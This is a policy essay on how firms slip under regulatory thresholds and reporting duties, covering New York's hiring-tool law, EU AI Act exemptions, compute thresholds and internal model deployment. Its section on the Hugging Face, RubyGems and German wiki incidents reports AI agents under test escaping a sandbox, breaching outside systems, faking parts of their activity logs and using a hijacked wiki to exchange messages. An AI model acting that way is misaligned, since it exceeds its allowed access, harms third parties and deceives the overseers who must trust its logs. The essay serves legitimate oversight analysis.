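The department has become more aggressive since then. Its commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Levine can issue subpoenas, which could help the department see how a company actually uses its scores. In October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

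So far the department has mostly publicised cases about other matters. Early in the year it pursued food delivery platforms over workers' pay and employment agencies over illegal fees, as Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a penalty under Local Law 144, although the department may have settled cases without announcing them. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

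### A European exemption that leaves a trace

The EU's AI Act also lets a firm judge its own case. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses may conclude that it is not high-risk after all, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The updated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives four grounds, any one of which can be enough. The provider must intend the system to

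- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

These grounds depend on what the provider intends, which the Act defines by the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider therefore has a reason to call its product "preparatory", much as a New York employer has a reason to call its tool "decision support". But a cautious manual is not enough if the provider promises in its brochure that the product will pick the ten best candidates, because the brochure counts too.

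A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its provider says about its purpose, so the exemption never applies to it. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job. The CV tool does this when it scores applicants, so its provider could not use the exemption even if a recruiter read every CV. A separate program that only extracts the text of each CV might qualify for the exemption.

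Wright and colleagues recommend a similar approach for New York City. They would cover every system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An outsider could then tell whether a system is covered by looking at the product. But an employer that barely considers the scores would need the same audit as one that follows them, so employers would lose a reason to rely on them less. That drawback seems acceptable when the alternative is that nobody can tell who is covered.

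Unlike the city's law, the Act requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning and register the system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty. According to an account on the legal news site Mondaq, the argument for abolition was that registering systems without significant risk would create an excessive compliance burden. The EU's two data protection bodies objected that the change would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*.

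*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both restored the duty to register. In the preamble to the final regulation, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but explains that it shortened the form to make registration more proportionate. The objection about cost has some force for a small developer with a truly harmless product, but it holds only if the provider has judged the risk correctly. Without the register, an authority would often not know which assessments to ask for.

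The shorter form mainly affects journalists, researchers and job applicants, who can still see that a provider has claimed the exemption but can no longer see why. National authorities can still demand the full assessment.

The register should make null compliance less of a problem in Europe than in New York City, but it will sometimes still be unclear whether a missing entry means that a provider is exempt or that it has broken the rule. A provider that decides its product is not on the list of sensitive uses, or is not an AI system at all, has nothing to register under this provision. Unless the law makes the provider prove that it is exempt, an authority has to find the product before it can question the decision. The high-risk duties for listed systems start only in December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many providers will claim the exemption or how often authorities will ask to see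 their reasons.

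## Staying under a threshold and splitting a system into parts

A phrase such as "substantially assist" leaves a firm to judge whether a rule covers it. A numerical threshold leaves less room for judgement, but a firm can still change the quantity being measured to stay below it. Suppose a law imposes duties costing €60,000 a year on every company with 50 or more employees. A company with 49 employees expects to earn an extra €5,000 a year from each person it hires. Hiring a fiftieth employee would leave it €55,000 a year worse off, and it would gain from growing only if it hired more than twelve people. Some companies that would otherwise have employed between 50 and 60 people therefore stop at 49, though a company that expects to grow to 500 has no reason to do so.

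### Measuring the response

To measure this response, researchers look for bunching, which is an unusual number of firms just below a threshold. They can't observe how many firms would have been there without the rule, so they estimate it from firms of other sizes. The number of companies usually falls smoothly as size increases. A researcher can fit a curve to the counts well below and well above the line, and use it to predict the counts nearby. The excess mass is the observed count just below the line minus the expected count. In this invented example the line is at 50 employees:

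| Employees | Firms observed | Firms expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47 | 108 | 104 |
| 48 | 118 | 102 |
| 49 | 174 | 100 |
| 50 | 52 | 98 |
| 51 | 68 | 96 |
| 52 | 80 | 94 |

There are 400 firms with 47 to 49 employees, and the curve predicts 306. The excess mass is therefore 94 firms, or 31 per cent of the expected number. There are 88 fewer firms than predicted just above the threshold, which suggests that most of the extra firms came from there.

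Those firms may have hired fewer people, declared fewer than they had, or moved some to a second company, and the excess mass does not show which. It is also an imperfect guide to the rule's cost, since firms may ignore an expensive rule if getting under the threshold would cost even more.

### Share values in the United States

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. From 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed both requirements for companies with a public float below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by insiders such as directors, and only its value on the last day of a company's second quarter counted. Under the rules until late 2005, a company that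 had crossed the threshold could return to the smaller category only by shrinking to a much smaller size.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies stayed small to keep the exemption. The 2008 draft compared exempt companies with a control group that had already crossed the threshold and so had little to gain from a lower float. It used 6,946 annual observations from before the Act (1999–2001) and after the first postponement (2003–2005). Relative to the control group, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float under $75 million a year later.

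Some of these companies did restrain their growth. Compared with smaller exempt companies, those with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3 per cent of total assets. They also paid cash to shareholders more often and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders by about 4 per cent.

Other responses mainly changed the timing of news and earnings. Exempt companies released more bad news in the second quarter, just before the float was measured. They were also less likely to report higher earnings that quarter, and their earnings rebounded more than usual in the third. The bad-news result comes from only 175 company-quarters, so its size is uncertain, but the earnings rebound is what one would expect if managers were pushing the share price down before the measurement.

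*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* suggests that the effect was modest and did not last. Using public floats from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015, it finds no detectable bunching below $75 million before the Act, some between 2003 and 2009, and almost none afterwards, even though Congress permanently exempted the smaller companies from the auditor's check in 2010. One possible reason is that the check had become cheaper, so companies had less to gain from avoiding it. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, however, reports significant bunching around several float thresholds that took effect between 1992 and 2012. Both papers find that companies respond to such thresholds, but they leave different impressions of how much the rules cost.

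### Headcounts in France

French companies with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and report their employment contracts to the labour ministry in detail. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012, revised 2016) used tax records to study about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Far fewer firms had 50 employees than 49. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47.

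Garicano and colleagues estimated from the whole distribution of firm sizes that the duties cost firms about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. In their model, firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and 58 employees stay at 49. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

However, the headcounts in those tax records are the employers' own figures. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated them from payroll records, using the tax form's definition of headcount. The spike at 49 disappeared, and many of the firms that had declared 49 employees turned out to have more.

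Askenazy and colleagues found a pattern of errors that honest mistakes would not explain. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 per cent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and firms with 52 to leave out three, which put the declared headcount at 49. A wrong headcount on the tax form brought no penalty, and labour inspectors did not use the figure. But it was often the only public information about a firm's size, and a trade union looking for firms without a works council had to rely on it. The share of firms with a council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the real headcount did.

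Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They pointed to heavy fines, more than 2,000 inspectors, and firms just under the threshold working longer hours and investing more per worker, as firms would if they were avoiding new hires. Their cost estimate also depends mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold, and less on the spike just below it. That shortage could remain after correcting for misreporting, but the spike is poor evidence that firms stopped growing. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that under-reported grew about as fast as the others.

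If a firm really keeps its workforce at 49, its records are accurate, and the remedy, if there is one, is to change the rule. If it has 53 employees but declares 49, an inspector can catch it by checking a second source that the firm can't easily alter. France had such a source in its payroll data but did not use it to enforce these duties.

### Chemicals that drop out of the record

A threshold can also hide information when a firm has done something useful. Under the US Toxics Release Inventory, factories must publish how much of each listed chemical they release, but generally only if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. A factory that cuts its use from 10,500 to 9,900 pounds no longer has to report, even if it releases as much as before.

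The gap can be measured in Massachusetts because factories there must report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. The form also asks factories that have stopped reporting a chemical to explain why, although only about a third answer. Stavins and Miller illustrate the method in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of the research project behind the estimates. In their example, a factory releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing of the second, which has dropped below the threshold. Users of the data normally read the missing figure as zero, so releases appear to fall by about half, from 1,000 to 495 pounds. The true total is 995 pounds if the factory still releases 500 pounds of the second chemical, or 970 if the second chemical has followed the average decline of 5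 per cent.

Applying these assumptions to the whole state, Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, estimated that up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in toxic releases may reflect missing reports. When she ranked factories by releases and divided them into four equal groups, up to 45 per cent could be in the wrong group. The 40 per cent is an upper limit because it assumes that a factory that stops reporting a chemical keeps releasing it at the last reported level indefinitely. It also does not show how many factories deliberately got below the threshold. Some will have cut their use for other reasons, such as cost, but the public loses the figures either way.

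### Compute and revenue lines for AI

The main thresholds in AI law count the operations that go into training a model, with the line at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes

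6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The two models would probably be almost equally capable, but the EU presumes systemic risk only for the second.

If developers respond as the firms in the opening example do, those that would end up slightly above the threshold have the strongest incentive to stay under it. The leading companies train models with far more than 10^25 operations, and cutting back enough to escape the duty would leave them well behind their competitors. A smaller developer planning to use 1.1 × 10^25 operations would lose much less, because it would only have to reduce training slightly.

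The French experience suggests checking how the number is produced. Developers calculate their own training compute, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. An honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore be for a model that actually used 1.04 × 10^25. Cloud providers' bills and chip logs could serve the same purpose as the French payroll data, but only if an authority can obtain them.

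The state laws use thresholds for both compute and revenue. California's $500 million revenue test includes a developer's affiliates, so a developer cannot avoid it by spreading sales across subsidiaries. Few companies would turn away customers to stay under such a limit. A larger, unintentional gap is that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell has almost no revenue, however powerful its models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would close part of this gap. Its basic duties would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue, and its tests for heavier duties also count spending on AI development.

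Developers also modify existing models, so a rule has to define when a changed model counts as new. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything the original developer does to a model after the first large training run is part of the same model, so renaming a retrained version does not restart the compute count. As a general guide, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Most customers use a tiny fraction of this to adapt a model, so the duties for model providers do not apply to them.

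A compute threshold treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses enough compute. This spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. A company can weaken a model's safety training with very little compute. Several companies could also modify the same model in turn, each using a fifth of the compute used to train the original, without any of them becoming a provider. The final model might differ greatly from the one the original developer evaluated.

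### Why compute lines weaken without anyone avoiding them

Better data and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that amount halves every year. A model that takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in three years with 2.5 × 10^24, a quarter of the European threshold. The new model would be as useful and as dangerous as the old one, but it would fall below the threshold, whether or not its developer had considered the law.

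Computation after training matters too. A model usually solves more hard problems if it can reason for longer, make several attempts and pick the best, or use tools such as a search engine. Two companies could start with the same model, and one could get much better results by using more computation for each answer. The thresholds count the operations used to train a model, not those used to run it for customers.

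*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI got better returns from further training a smaller model. California had not yet passed its law, so OpenAI was not trying to stay under the state's threshold. People could easily mistake a similar drop near 10^26 operations today for such an attempt.

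Lawmakers have provided some ways to adjust the rules. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year. Such powers also give developers less reason to stay just below a threshold, because they cannot be sure that a model there will remain exempt. However, this uncertainty also makes it harder for honest developers to plan.

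### Splitting the company or the system

A company can stay under a size threshold by splitting in two. Garicano and colleagues looked for this in France, where the number of firms drops at 50 employees. The drop also appeared among independent firms, so subsidiaries could not explain all of it. But it was less pronounced when they counted each business group's subsidiaries together, which they thought could indicate some restructuring. This is weak evidence of splitting, because groups have many other reasons to own small companies.

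*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) predicts that firms may fragment, modularise or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid thresholds without making them much safer. This is plausible, since a vendor of software that ranks job applicants might sell it as two products, only one of which does the ranking. However, the vendor would gain little if the law still covered the ranking product. Under the AI Act, a company that combines the parts and sells the result under its own name would also normally be responsible for the whole system.

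The more common problem is that companies combine many companies' products into AI services for ordinary commercial reasons. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh describe how these services work by passing data between suppliers. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company in the chain cannot see who else is involved or what they do. For example, a company may know its direct supplier but not that supplier's suppliers.

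AI agents lengthen these chains because they can choose which tools to use as they work. For example, an insurer might use an agent to handle claims for storm damage. When a customer in Newport, Wales, files a claim, the agent could look up "Newport" in a weather service, receive data for Newport, Rhode Island, and reject the claim because there was no storm there.

The weather service's log shows a correct answer to the question it received. The language model supplier's log shows that the model reasoned sensibly from the weather data. The insurer has kept only the claim and the rejection letter. Each record is accurate, but none reveals the mistake on its own. To find it, an inspector would have to compare the claim with the weather query, which is difficult if they share no case number and may be impossible if the model supplier deletes its logs after 30 days. Repeating the claim might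 not help either, because the agent could word its query differently or the supplier could have replaced the model.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) discusses three measures that would make such cases easier to trace: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier attached to every request would let the inspector match the insurer's records with the weather service's, but someone would still have to keep the logs. The AI Act will require suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access the provider needs, though many free and open-source components are exempt. This helps the provider understand its own system but does not guarantee a single record of each decision.

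Splitting a system among suppliers can also leave an inspector more evidence. If the insurer had built everything itself, the exchange between the agent and the weather data might have left no record, or only one that the insurer could delete. An outside supplier keeps its own log, if only for billing, and has less reason to hide the insurer's mistakes. These logs help only if an authority can identify the suppliers and has power over all of them.

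### Whether any AI firm has done this

As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or researcher seems to have shown publicly that an AI firm shrank a model or split a system because of a rule. The studies of French employers, small listed companies and factories make such behaviour plausible, but they cannot show that it has happened in AI.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that no developer has deliberately stayed under a threshold. The rules are recent, and many developers do not publish their training compute. There are also far fewer large models than French companies, so a cluster just below the threshold is harder to distinguish from chance. If an average of three models a year would normally fall just below 10^25 operations, chance alone would produce six or more about one year in twelve. A convincing case is more likely to come from a single company's documents, such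 as records showing that engineers planned a larger training run and reduced it after a lawyer pointed out the threshold.

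## Keeping systems internal, closed or out of a jurisdiction

A developer can train a model far above every compute threshold and still have little to disclose if it never releases the model. SB 53 requires a public report on a new frontier model only when the developer makes it available to others. The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on companies that place them on the European market. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can therefore go on for months before outsiders learn that the model exists.

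Suppose a developer lets its engineers use a new model from April and starts selling it in September. The public has no report on the model for those five months, although it may be more capable than anything on sale. If the developer decides in August to keep the model for internal use, the public never gets a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that developers may also run internal models with fewer safeguards.

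A rule that applies only once a model is released gives most developers only a weak reason to delay release. If the model would earn $50 million a month and the paperwork costs $3 million, a month's delay costs far more than it saves. The reason to delay is stronger if the model is worth almost as much inside the company, for example because it speeds up work on its successor, or if release also brings a risk of large lawsuits. But many unreleased models are experiments that the developer never meant to sell. The rule doesn't cover these models, but it also isn't why they were kept internal.

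Both laws cover some internal use. SB 53 requires confidential summaries of certain internal risk assessments. The AI Act's preamble treats a model as on the market if its developer builds it into a product sold in Europe. It does not treat a model as on the market if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that writes the code for a European chatbot is essential to it. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, argues that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system internally, or uses its output in the EU. Even on that reading, the Act exempts tests done before any deployment.

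### The Hugging Face incident in California

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a more capable unreleased model.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

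The law defines four categories of these incidents, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, use the same four. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the category for models that deceive their developer could apply, and the incident had to meet all three of its conditions.

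The model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is fairly strong evidence of deception, but it became public more than two weeks after the state announced its view.

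The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and had not designed the test to elicit an attack on a real company. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to produce the deceptive behaviour.

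Finally, the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, since the damage was limited and far from mass injury. A developer that wants to avoid reporting can nearly always argue that one of the three conditions is not met.

California's law leaves out most near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This was partly lawmakers' choice, as a California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists an amendment that narrowed some incident categories to events that actually result in harm. OpenAI had at least two warnings before the attack. A team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and after an alert on 27 June staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging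 Face breach*. Neither warning involved an injury, so California would probably not have heard of them even if OpenAI had recognised how serious they were.

The state might not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, produced far more detail, but OpenAI limited its scope. Mission Local reports that it covered 18 days and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

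OpenAI gained little in California by not having released the stronger model, because the same harm requirement would have applied to a model with millions of users.

### The European duty and the second model

In Europe, it mattered much more whether the model had been released. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the attack was an internal research model that was never put on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that the attack probably fell outside the reporting rules for this reason.

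One reply is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has reporting duties. The other reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. A company that intended to keep its test closed could say that it never carried out a real-world test, even though the effect on Hugging Face would have been much the same.

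Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If only the unreleased model had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have rested solely on the real-world testing argument. An AI company's duty to report an attack should not depend on whether an older model was also involved.

OpenAI did notify the AI Office. The victim of such an attack has clearer duties than the developer. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that ordinary breach notification rules still apply to the victim, while the law is less settled on who is responsible for an agent's acts.

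### RubyGems and the German wiki

In September, outside researchers revealed two earlier incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In May, the agents had targeted RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and had taken over a disused German-language wiki to exchange messages.

RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had used the site only for harmless tasks and for gathering public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the company could not confirm researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

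| Incident | Known effects | Formal report to the AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Private code copied and login details obtained | Yes |
| RubyGems | Registrations suspended for four days, more than 500 files removed | No, as of 18 September |
| German wiki | About 18,000 posts, no measurable harm shown | Accounts conflict |

Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report had arrived. He would not say when OpenAI sent it. If OpenAI sent it after the researchers went public, the AI Office would have learned little from it that was not already in the news.

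Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly. The Act leaves room for this by defining a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A lawyer could reasonably argue that four days without new accounts doesn't meet that definition. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But The Next Web notes that no clear deadline applies when a model behaves in unintended ways and causes no concrete harm.

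OpenAI may have had reasons not to report other than a wish to avoid attention. It may not have connected its agents with the trouble at RubyGems until the researchers did, or it may have believed the agents were too early in development for the Act to apply. The public evidence is not enough to determine its motive. The case does show that the AI Office depends on the developer to notice an incident, link it to its own models and judge it serious.

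The AI Office has since tested how far its powers reach. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three other companies during tests. The AI Office was not satisfied with the files the two developers had volunteered earlier. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption places testing outside the AI Office's powers. If they are right, it can demand the files on a chatbot but not on the more capable model being tested to replace it.

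Keeping a model internal does not protect its developer from being sued over harm the model does. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's published account of the May and June warnings could help the state prove its case. A developer that sees this may contain its tests better, which the law should encourage, or disclose less about the next failure.

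Nobody knows how many such failures developers have kept to themselves. In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had got out of a test environment. Meta later disclosed an incident of its own. The others may have had no incidents, failed to detect them or chosen not to mention them. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI kept its strongest model internal to avoid a reporting duty. It was still testing the model, as developers do before a release.

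### Companies that stopped reporting to investors

Some US rules on cyberattacks also apply only to companies in the securities reporting system. Merken and Scarcella explain that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Companies can leave the reporting system, and then they no longer have this duty.

Investors say a US company is "going dark" when it stops filing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A company can usually do this if it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record and its shares are not listed on a major exchange. Investors who hold shares through a broker generally do not count separately, so a company with thousands of investors can qualify. Its shares can still trade on less regulated markets, but buyers no longer get the audited accounts and other reports that the law required.

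Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, studied nearly 500 companies that did this between 1998 and 2004. The number doing so rose sharply after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and they attributed the rise largely to the Act. Share prices fell by about 10 per cent on average when companies announced the decision.

They found evidence for two explanations. Many of the companies were small and struggling, with poor prospects, and the Act had made reporting more expensive for them. In other companies, controlling insiders seemed to want less outside scrutiny so that they could keep benefiting at the expense of other shareholders. This was more likely where governance and investor protection were weak.

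Either explanation could account for the fall in share prices. Investors may have feared that insiders would exploit them, or they may have taken the decision to mean that the company could no longer afford its accountants. Managers can also have both motives, since those who want less scrutiny can truthfully say that they are saving money.

This is better evidence of firms leaving an oversight system than anything available for AI, because a company that goes dark files a form to say so, and researchers can compare its earlier accounts with those of companies that stayed. The decision also costs insiders who own shares money, because the share price falls. A developer that decides not to release a model files nothing, and outsiders may never learn that it considered a release. The comparison suggests that some AI developers would give up a release to avoid scrutiny, most likely those with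 the least to gain from selling the model, but it can't be used to estimate how many.

### Liability and models that anyone can download

A developer can also release a model without letting outsiders see much of it. Customers of a closed model send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numerical values set in training, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download and run it. A university researcher can then test it without asking permission, study its internal workings and repeat the test years later on the same version. The developer of a closed model can refuse her an account or replace the model halfway through her study.

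Liability for other people's misuse may discourage open release. A developer can block the accounts of criminals it finds using a closed model, but it can't recall downloaded copies of an open one, and users can remove the safety training from those copies. Open release also tends to bring in less direct revenue. Suppose a closed release would earn $200 million and an open one $5 million, and either would lead to an expected $10 million in misuse claims. The developer would still sell access to the closed model but would not publish the weights, even though open release carries no greater risk.

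This was one of the main objections to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee and would harm open-source research. Legislators had tried to address part of the objection by limiting the bill's shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

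Open release also carries risks, and liability is supposed to discourage releases that do more harm than good. If a model could help someone attack a hospital's network, the developer should weigh that before publishing it, because a published model can never be withdrawn. However, a developer that pays for the harm but receives none of the benefit to outside researchers will publish too few models. Liability can therefore prevent both harmful and useful releases. Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous the model is, so the argument for shielding open release from liability is much stronger for a small language model than for one that is expert at hacking.

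Open weights also make some things harder to inspect. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the original developer has no logs of what it did. An inspector investigating an accident could obtain the model easily, but might not find out who ran it or how they had changed it.

Recent release decisions do not show that liability has led developers to keep models closed. In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight language models, its first since 2019. It had delayed them for more safety tests because, its chief executive Sam Altman said, the weights could not be taken back after release. Mark Zuckerberg also cited safety when he wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba continued to publish strong models. In 2026 State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, cited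 the large number of freely available models, many developed overseas, as a reason not to call for a complete pause in AI development, according to Mission Local.

Companies may prefer to cite safety as their reason for keeping model weights closed when their lawyers are worried about lawsuits. But developers also keep weights closed to protect their revenue and stop competitors from copying their models, and they would still have those reasons if nobody could sue.

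The EU's AI Act, by contrast, partly encourages openness by exempting providers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Outsiders can use these models, but researchers who get the weights may lack documents about how the developer trained the model.

### Products kept out of Europe

Companies have withheld several AI products from the EU and blamed its laws. Apple said in June 2024 that it would delay Apple Intelligence features there because the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, would force it to open its systems to other companies in ways that could weaken privacy and security. It brought most of the features to European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its main complaint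 was about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training.

Meta's licence for the Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. Researchers living in the EU therefore could not lawfully download the models to study them. Meta's decision reduced the number of people who could inspect the models, although the weights were still public elsewhere.

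A rule that delays a product can also make it easier to inspect, because a company that risks being kept out of a market has a reason to answer the regulator's questions. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data protection regulator said it had not received enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, after talking with the regulator and making some changes.

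None of these companies said it was trying to escape inspection, and the laws they named mostly concern competition and personal data. They also had an interest in blaming regulation, since each was lobbying to loosen it. Still, when a company offers a product in the United States and Britain but not in the EU, a European rule or cost is a likely reason. When it holds a product back everywhere, including places with hardly any AI law, security or commercial reasons are more likely.

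One example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted worldwide in April 2026 because it could find and exploit software flaws. European institutions pressed for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission would ensure it had access if needed once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Security was a good reason to keep Mythos from the public, but a weaker one for withholding it from a regulator that can protect what it receives.

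## How much of AI's opacity is due to oversight rules

AI developers were secretive before the main AI laws took effect. In 2020 OpenAI published the make-up of GPT-3's training data. In March 2023 it published nothing comparable for GPT-4, more than two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (Open Future, 2024) attributes the change to competition. The new AI rules therefore cannot have caused most of the opacity that existed by 2025. They may have added to it since, and older law, especially copyright, may have contributed earlier.

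### Competition, haste and ignorance

Since 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers of large general-purpose models on how much they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes some companies' reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic wrote that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures on training compute could help rivals and attackers reconstruct its methods. None of the quoted reasons mentions lawsuits or regulators. This is only weak evidence that such concerns played no part, because a company is unlikely to announce that it is keeping evidence from claimants.

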